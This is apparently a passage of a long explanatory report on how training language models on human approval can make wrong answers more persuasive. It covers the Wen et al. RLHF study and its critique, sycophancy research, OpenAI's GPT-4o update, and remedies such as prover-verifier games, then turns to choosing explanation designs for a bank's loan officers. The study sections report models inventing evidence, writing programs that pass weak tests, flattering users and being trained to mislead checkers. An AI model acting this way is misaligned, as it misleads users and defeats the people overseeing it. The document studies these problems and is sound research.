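Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The last column is the overreliance rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second row, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

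The first two columns of results also show roughly which outputs gained approval, if correctness is treated as unchanged. Each additional wrong output accepted adds one approval and one error, while each additional right output accepted adds one approval and removes one error. Out of every 100 programs, evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. On the reading task, they accepted about eight more wrong answers and one more right one with the general reward, and about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones with the other reward.

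Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result was not caused by a few gullible evaluators. People also tried at least as hard when evaluating the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted only 75% and 100% as approval. Someone who moved from "not sure" to "probably right" about a wrong answer therefore counts as misled. Part of the increase may come from people who would otherwise have been undecided, although evaluators also accepted wrong answers with full confidence more often after the model was trained.

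### How the justifications changed

Before RLHF, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, or by citing irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, it argued consistently for one answer, its reasoning errors were harder to spot, and its evidence looked relevant even when the model had invented it. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing.

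The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program relied on tests they wrote, which were usually simple. In one case, a trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first one that the evaluator tried.

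Wen and colleagues measured the structure of the programs but relied on examples and evaluators' comments to describe the arguments, so their study doesn't show how common each change in the arguments was. They call the behaviour "unintended" because nobody instructed the models to mislead. A model can learn it because certain kinds of text earned higher rewards.

Existing methods of detecting deception may not help. The researchers tried one that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the wrong programs from their own model.

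### Time limits, small models and a simple reward

Finishing a 5,000-token passage in three minutes would mean reading about 1,250 words a minute, several times faster than most people read. Evaluators must have skimmed or searched the passage, which helps explain why they made so many mistakes even before RLHF. People with more time would probably have caught more of the invented evidence, but the experiment did not vary the time limit, so it can't show how much more. Wen and colleagues point out, however, that the people whose preferences developers collect often spend only about a minute on a judgement.

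It may also be easier to train a small model to be persuasive than to be correct. A larger model that can answer most of the questions could earn approval by answering them correctly, but it might also make subtler errors on questions that are too hard for it. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

The researchers chose the coding reward as a stand-in for people's judgements because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated the evaluators well, but the result still shows mainly that training against weak tests produces programs that pass weak tests, which could happen without any human feedback.

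### Missing text in the reading task

The most thorough published criticism, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, concerns the training set-up. They inspected the experiment's code and found that the reading model could rarely have known the right answer, because the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

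A reward model without access to the story can't reward an answer for being correct, only for having an argument that sounds good. In the formula, *a* is almost equal to *w*, so the only way to raise the reward is to sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter for about 98% of its answers, as if it were guessing and then defending the guess.

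They then repeated the training with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they used the new model but cut the stories short again, it did little better than guessing after training, so the missing text made a large difference.

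This is strong evidence against treating the reading result as typical of RLHF. It is weaker evidence that RLHF doesn't make wrong answers more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge the new model's arguments. The model was still wrong on 28% of the questions, and people might have accepted more of those answers than before. Chandna and colleagues also tested only the general reward, one of the three versions in the original experiment, partly because each run took eight powerful processors about three days.

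The coding task had similar faults. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics did not re-run this task, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the coding result.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many companies with less computing power also cut long inputs, and that it withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent supervisors who don't have time to check a long document. It stands by its claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. The critics object that judges in the earlier work this design was based on had other help in assessing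 arguments. They also object that the original paper doesn't mention these choices, although a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story.

Withholding the story is a reasonable way to study supervisors who can't check an answer, such as, perhaps, a busy loan officer. But the experiment also cut the story for the language model, which left it unable to work out the right answer. A bank's model normally has the whole file, so the original reading experiment probably overstates how much RLHF would mislead the bank's officers.

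The critics say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already affected products trained on feedback from their users. They question how far the incentive appears when paid annotators give the feedback, because annotators judge answers to questions that are not about themselves.

### Sycophancy

Users have more reason than annotators to favor answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may agree with a mistaken opinion, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or praise poor work because the user wrote it.

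The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that sycophancy is a general property of models trained with RLHF. In preference data from the AI company Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on a reward model learned from such preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful. This finding differs from that of Wen and colleagues because a person can approve a sycophantic answer without finding its argument convincing. She may approve because she already believed the conclusion, much as participants in Scurich and Shniderman's study judged research sounder when it agreed with them.

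A model trained on human approval can adapt its reasons to the listener. A loan officer who asks "This applicant looks risky, doesn't she?" may receive a well-written justification for rejecting the application, while a colleague who likes the applicant receives one for approving it. Both officers could rate their explanations highly, even though at least one would be making the wrong decision.

### The GPT-4o update

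OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update after users complained that it flattered them too much. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a case in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this incredibly powerful instead of questioning it.

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a follow-up post, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the company's primary reward signal,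 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI also had warnings that it did not follow. Before a release, the company gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of the old one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that these ratings were positive and persuaded OpenAI to launch the update, although some expert testers had found the model slightly "off". OpenAI's other pre-launch tests did not detect the problem. Users' approval was both part of the training signal and evidence that the training had worked, whereas an independent check has to use a different measure from the one in training.

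The episode involved a widely used product, so the objections about small models and missing text don't apply. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and the company presented it as an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that changed only the thumbs-up signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

### Experiments in which users rate flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether people prefer answers that take their side. Its three experiments gave 2,405 people advice about conflicts with other people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Some received responses that endorsed their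 behaviour, and others received responses that criticised it.

| | Effect of endorsing responses compared with critical ones |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% to 15% higher |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% to 8% higher |
| Willingness to ask it again | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% to 62% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% to 28% lower |

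In the imagined conflicts, people given endorsing responses moved further from the consensus and rated the advice more highly. Of the experiments in this group, these come closest to comparing ratings with correct judgements, although Reddit's verdict is a social norm and not a fact. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so the results show that endorsement changed people's views but not whether it made them less accurate. In a separate test by Cheng and colleagues, 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

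People may not notice that an answer is flattering them. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated flattering and critical responses as about equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford Report (2026) that users are aware that models flatter people, but they can know this in general and still miss it in a particular answer.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference in ratings may come from participants disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. The chatbots also gave personal advice, where people have a stake in being told they behaved well. A loan officer has less at stake in a stranger's application, unless she has already decided or must defend an earlier decision.

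In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without instructions to three versions with instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, the "soft" version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the "hard" version to agree even at the expense of accuracy. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was right at the end 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, the soft version 44.7% and the hard version 8.7%. All four scored 53% to 54% on general knowledge questions without such pressure, so the instructions mainly changed how the model responded to disagreement.

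The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The objective version got the lowest ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and its trust rating was 3.73, compared with 4.26. Its respect rating was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. These differences were statistically significant, but the ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one.

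In a second study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. A language model graded the emails, which improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points out of 5, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. Based on the ratings in the first study, a developer would have rejected the objective version, even though in the second study it helped people write at least as well as the other versions did.

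Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the accuracy test and the ratings come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that people preferred inaccurate answers. The ratings concern policy opinions, which have no correct answer. The instructions changed both the model's tone and how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. For a test with right answers, Naveed and Fain cite Bo and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which sycophantic assistance could keep novices from correcting misconceptions in a technical task.

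More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. People noticed the increase in flattery, but warmth ratings peaked at the middle level, which combined support with balanced analysis. In most conditions, the ratings fell once the flattery became obvious. Naveed and Fain similarly found that users rated a strongly flattering model no higher than the ordinary one. Training on approval may therefore push a model towards the amount of agreement users find most pleasant, rather than towards ever more agreement. That amount can still be too much, since the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini gave up many of its correct answers under pressure and users rated it as highly as any other version.

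### Rewarding correct answers directly

The simplest remedy is to train on correctness instead of approval. Wen and colleagues tried this by rewarding the reading model only for correct answers and the coding model only for programs that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards.

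The reward depended only on the reading model's final answer, so the training did nothing to improve its arguments. Evaluators generally found them unconvincing and often chose "not sure", and approval rose only slightly or even fell. The researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the output, which also made the rate of accepted errors look lower. For code, people's confidence became better matched to whether the programs worked.

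A bank could use this method only for questions whose answers it can check, such as whether a file lists a late payment. The bank can't score whether a justification gives an officer the right reasons, and it may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach still uses human feedback but changes when people give it. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. A shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks, because the customer discovers the truth only after buying it.

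*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In the shop example, the evaluator would first see that the customer bought the television and found the feature missing. The method simulates outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow. The paper argues that a simulation can help even when the AI itself generates it.

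The researchers tested the method on simulated advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. When the model was trained on immediate feedback, its ratings rose while users did worse at getting what they needed. Training on feedback given after outcomes were simulated largely corrected this, and the resulting models also did better with human participants. During training, however, a language model played the user, and the researchers knew what each user wanted and what each product offered. In lending, the simulation would have to predict whether a borrower will repay, as the bank's credit model already does, so the feedback would reward any mistake the two share.

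Seeing outcomes may also not be enough to make people reward useful justifications. In the retirement benefits experiment by Shymanski et al., people saw their test results before rating the explanations, but their ratings still did not reliably separate useful explanations from empty ones.

In response to the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is measured later, but it is still a kind of approval. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that had endorsed them, so a measure based on continued use could favour flattery too.

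### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

Prover-verifier games make it part of the training that a checker can follow the justification. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI described such a method in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using grade-school maths problems. It alternates between two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
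2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Ordinary RLHF often keeps the same reward model throughout, so the language model can keep exploiting its weaknesses. The game is meant to lower *w* in the formula, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, while keeping *a* high.

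Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check. Wen and colleagues similarly got unconvincing arguments when they rewarded only correct answers. When Kirchner and colleagues used the prover-verifier game, people working under a time limit became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

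The second result is a drawback as well as a test of the method, because the training produces a model that is good at misleading people, and the developer has to make sure that users only ever get the helpful one. The helpful model also gained less accuracy than it would have from training for correctness alone. The method needs problems with known answers during training, and maths solutions are unusually easy to check line by line. A justification for rejecting a borrower doesn't have steps that a small model could verify in the same way.

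### Helping the people who judge

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and give evaluators more help. Wen and colleagues list several ways language models could help, including splitting a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, and debate, in which models argue for different answers before a human judge. They note that few researchers have checked whether such help works on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on approval would produce. The effects of such help can also be hard to interpret. The arguments on both sides in Palod and colleagues' study, for example, may simply have made people more sceptical.

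Warning users appears to be less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels improved people's judgement of a flattering chatbot, but didn't change its effect on how right they felt in a conflict or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who used ratings to evaluate the labels would therefore have overestimated their value.

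## Choosing explanation designs by ratings or by results

When a design team builds several explanation designs, asks users to rate them and launches the favourite, it selects for what people like, as developers do on a larger scale when they train a model on human approval. How much this improves the accuracy of users' decisions depends on how closely ratings and accuracy agree across the designs.

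### The expected gain from the best-rated design

Suppose the bank builds ten designs and launches the one with the highest average rating. Compared with launching one of the ten at random, the expected gain in decision accuracy is

expected gain = *r* × *s* × *m*.

Here *r* is the correlation across designs between average rating and accuracy, *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy across designs, and *m* is how many standard deviations the top-rated design's rating is expected to be above the average rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, *m* is about 0.56 for two designs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Multiplying *m* by *r* and *s* gives the top-rated design's expected lead in accuracy over the average design.

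The table uses ten designs whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Its last column shows how many people per design would have to make scored decisions for the bank to choose as well by results as by ratings.

| Correlation between ratings and accuracy | Expected gain from the best-rated design | People per design in an equally useful accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +3.2 points | 24 |
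| 0.5 | +2.3 points | 8 |
| 0.2 | +0.9 points | 1 |
| −0.2 | −0.9 points | even one person does better |

These figures are illustrative and assume that ratings and accuracy are normally distributed across designs. Nobody has pooled enough experiments to estimate the correlation for AI explanations. The top row roughly matches the usability studies in which users preferred the better design about three times in four. The assumed spread of 3 points may be too large, since Haag's meta-analysis found no clear difference between types of explanation. If the spread were 1 point, even choosing by a perfect measure would gain only 1.5 points.

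Building more designs raises *m*, which increases both the gain from choosing by a good measure (top row) and the loss from choosing by a bad one (bottom row). Going from ten designs to twenty raises *m* by about a fifth.

### Noise in ratings and in accuracy tests

The last column comes from a formula that Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, derived for product experiments at Google. Companies often can't wait for the outcome they care about, such as whether users are still visiting in a year, so they choose between product changes by a quicker measure. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of such a measure as the correlation between its observed result and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

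quality = *c* ÷ √(1 + *v*).

The term *c* is the correlation the experiment would show without noise, and *v* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the real differences between product changes. Adding participants reduces the noise but doesn't change *c*.

A small accuracy test is also only a stand-in for officers' accuracy at work. If the test cases resemble real ones, *c* is 1 and the only problem is noise. If individual officers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and *n* officers test each design, *v* is 15² ÷ (3² × *n*), or 25 ÷ *n*. The test's quality is then 0.71 with 25 officers per design and 0.20 with one. Choosing by ratings that correlate with accuracy at 0.2 is therefore about as good as testing each design with one officer and picking the one with the highest score.

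With ten officers per design, scoring decisions has a quality of 0.53, so ratings with a correlation of 0.7 would be a better basis for choosing. Tripuraneni and colleagues likewise conclude that, in product experiments, the best measure depends on the size of the experiment. They could estimate *c* because they had records of 307 past experiments. To do the same, a bank would need ratings and accuracy for many earlier designs, which few organisations are likely to have.

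Noise also makes the winner look better than it is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper about training models on imperfect rewards, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a score equals the true value plus random noise. The real share of a high score's lead over the average equals the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. In the test with 25 officers per design, both variances are 9, so half of the lead is luck. The winner of ten would typically score 6.5 points above the average design but really be 3.3 points better. The bank should therefore expect accuracy to be lower after the launch than in the test, even if nothing has gone wrong.

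Random noise of this kind can weaken the link between a score and the true value but can't reverse it. In the paper's experiments, the true value eventually fell while the imperfect score kept rising, so something besides noise was involved. The result in the bottom row of the table likewise can't come from noise alone. It requires a feature that raises ratings and lowers accuracy, such as confident prose that makes wrong advice easier to accept.

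### How often researchers test explanations with people

Designers could look to published research for designs that have already worked, but most papers that introduce an XAI method don't test it with people. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 such papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that:

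- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable.
- 58% included a quantitative evaluation.
- 22% included a study with users, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the field.

Experts tested the explanations in only about 5% of the papers. Computed evaluations became somewhat more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

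Examples that look reasonable are weak evidence of an explanation's quality because their appearance also depends on the quality of the model. If a credit model has learned a nonsensical rule, a faithful explanation will look wrong, and a reader who judges by appearance will prefer an unfaithful one that looks reasonable. Nauta and colleagues cite a case in which heatmaps that supposedly explained an image classifier closely resembled the output of a program that only detects edges.

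Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 XAI papers in a large database, of which 253 had titles or abstracts containing phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253 and counted 128 with some form of human study, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

This is probably a large undercount. The search did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment, and it missed papers that mention their participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues read every paper, so their 22% is the better estimate for leading conferences, but it stops in 2020 and doesn't cover the rest of the field.

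The studies that Suh and colleagues found were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many studies asked participants "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared the new method with an obviously worse one, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. So a paper can count as tested with people even if it only collected ratings.

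### Missing shared measures

Even researchers who test explanations with people often can't compare their results. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where researchers tried to agree on reusable experiments. One participant, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explainable AI systems, many with overlapping or ambiguous names. Another, Nava Tintarev, pointed out that researchers have seldom repeated one another's studies of explainable AI. Stumpf said the field lacks consistent measures of satisfaction, understanding, trust and reliance.

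One of the seminar's proposals is to ask people how well they understand the system and to test them, so that researchers can see whether the two measures agree. Speith also wants researchers to state whether people are supposed to understand the explanation, the output or the model. For example, a loan officer may understand the sentence "two late payments raised the risk" without understanding why the model rejected this applicant and accepted another with three late payments.

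Without shared measures, researchers can't combine enough designs from different laboratories to estimate the correlation in the selection formula.

### The case for ratings

The most obvious advantage of ratings over scored decisions is that they are easier to collect. The bank can get them from a dozen officers in an afternoon, without assembling applications with known outcomes. If several designs lead to similar accuracy and similar numbers of missed errors, the bank should choose the one that officers prefer.

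Ratings may also predict whether people will keep using a tool, which accuracy scores would not show if the experiment required people to use it. The evidence for this is limited. In Abbaspour Onari and colleagues' mushroom experiment, reported trust was barely related to how often people had let the AI decide.

Effort and frustration are partly subjective, so it makes sense to ask people about them. Liao and colleagues argue that questionnaires or observed behaviour are the best way to measure qualities that depend on the user, such as whether an explanation is easy to follow. They consider people's own answers the ideal measure of whether an explanation fits what they already know. A high score on that measure is not always good, since an explanation can fit a mistaken belief.

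Some people also want reasons for their own sake. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why even if nothing will change, and only she can say whether she feels she got an answer. If she instead wants to contest the decision, which Liao and colleagues list among people's aims in seeking explanations, she needs the true reason. A polite paragraph about "our lending criteria" might satisfy her but give her nothing to challenge.

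| Aim | What ratings show | What else the bank should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Officers use the tool | Whether they expect to use it | Actual use after several months |
| The tool takes little effort | How demanding it feels | Time spent on each application |
| Applicants feel that they got an answer | Whether they do | Nothing, if this is the whole aim |
| Applicants can contest a decision | Whether they feel able to | Whether the reasons are true, and whether applicants can find an error |
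| Officers understand the model | How well they think they understand it | Tested understanding |
| Officers decide accurately | Little without evidence from earlier designs | Decision accuracy and overreliance |

Explanations can also serve aims other than accurate decisions. Stumpf and colleagues consider joint performance and reliance irrelevant when an auditor uses explanations to check a system for problems such as unfairness. They recommend measuring whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanations reflect it truthfully and cover enough cases. They also recommend measuring the auditor's trust in the system, which is a doubtful measure because an auditor can trust a system whose faults she has missed.

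### A staged evaluation

A bank can use cheap methods such as ratings to remove faulty designs, then run the expensive decision tests only on the few that remain.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking that explanations accurately reflect the model before showing them to anyone. Nauta and colleagues describe a check that scrambles the model's parameters and computes the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. A change doesn't prove that the original explanation was right, but the check takes almost no effort. It also makes later ratings more useful, because in Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings gave some indication of understanding only when the explanations were correct.

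The bank could then test the designs with people in three stages:

1. **Ratings.** About a dozen officers use each design on a few applications, rate how clear and demanding it is, and say what each part of the screen means. The bank repairs or drops designs that officers misread. It keeps designs that they merely dislike, because some unpopular aids improve decisions.
2. **Comprehension tests.** Officers predict the model's output for new applications, including some that it gets wrong, and say what would change the output. Liao and colleagues also suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation when the model is uncertain. Poor results show the bank what to fix, but they are not enough to reject a design, because proxy tasks can favour the wrong one.
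3. **Scored decisions.** Officers decide on applications with known outcomes, some of which the AI gets wrong. A baseline group sees the AI's recommendation without an explanation.

Stumpf and colleagues give an example design for the last stage, set in a hospital. One intensive care bed is free, and nurses choose which of ten patients gets it. They decide first without the AI, then again after seeing its ranking of the patients by urgency. The baseline group sees only the ranking, and two other groups each also see a different kind of explanation. The AI is right in 80% of the cases, and the researchers report results separately for cases where it is right and where it is wrong. At the end, the nurses fill in questionnaires on trust, helpfulness and satisfaction.

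The baseline keeps the bank from crediting explanations with a benefit that comes from the AI's advice. The separate results show whether users accept more of the AI's mistakes with one design than with another.

The hospital design asks people to decide before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, so it can reduce overreliance by itself. If the bank's officers will normally see the recommendation immediately, the experiment should show it immediately too. Otherwise the test may make every explanation design look safer than it will be at work.

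Choosing how many AI errors to include involves a similar compromise. Another group at the seminar, planning a study of medical images, suggested three errors in 20 cases, since people who see many mistakes may quickly lose trust in the system. But with three errors, researchers have only three chances to measure each participant's overreliance.

Stumpf and colleagues, discussing fairness, raise a further difficulty with lending, which is that nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The test cases therefore have to come from loans that the bank approved, which leaves out many of the applicants on whom officers and the model would disagree. Experienced officers could judge some refused applications without a time limit, but the score would then measure agreement with those officers instead of repayment.

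### How many participants the decision test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

For a 4-point difference in accuracy and a standard deviation of 15 points, this gives 15.7 × (15 ÷ 4)², or about 220 people per group. Comparing two designs with a baseline would take about 660 people in total. The standard deviation is an assumption. On Baer and colleagues' 20-question test, it ranged from 12.5 to 23.7 points, which would mean about 150 to 550 people per group. Detecting a 2-point difference would take four times as many people.

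Part of the spread in scores is due to chance, and that part shrinks as each person decides more cases. The next table assumes that officers are right 80% of the time on average, that their real accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and that each application takes three minutes.

| Applications per officer | Standard deviation of scores | Officers per group | Total hours for three groups |
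|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 points | 220 | 330 |
| 20 | 12.0 points | 140 | 420 |
| 40 | 10.2 points | 100 | 600 |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 80 | 1,200 |

Longer sessions require fewer participants but take more working time in total. A large bank would do better with many officers and short sessions, while a small one may have to run longer sessions with fewer officers. Recruiting members of the public would be cheaper, but they lack the knowledge that officers use to challenge the AI.

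Having each officer use two designs would cut the cost further. If about 80 officers each decided 20 applications with one design and 20 with the other, the bank could detect the same 4-point difference, because differences in skill between officers would cancel out. If each officer used only one design for 20 applications, the test would take about 280 officers. The saving depends on a design helping all officers about equally, and on what they learn from one explanation not affecting how they do with the next. The second assumption is risky because explanations are partly meant to teach people about the model.

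Differences in overreliance can be easier to detect because they are sometimes much larger, such as the 15-point gap between the two formats in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on the fat content of meals. If each officer sees four errors, and officers' true rates of accepting errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the bank would need about 70 officers per group to detect a gap of that size.

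A 4-point gain in accuracy is also ambitious. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it is about three times the average benefit Haag found from adding explanations to AI advice. A test of this size would probably miss a typical benefit, so a statistically insignificant result would not show that the explanations are useless.

Choosing between designs takes less evidence than proving that one is better. With 25 officers for each of ten designs, picking the design with the most accurate decisions would gain about 3.3 points on average, under the assumptions of the selection formula. The bank often couldn't show that the winner is better than the runner-up, but it doesn't need to if the two cost the same to run. It does need the larger test to decide whether to use explanations at all, because a recommendation alone is cheaper to provide and quicker for officers to read.
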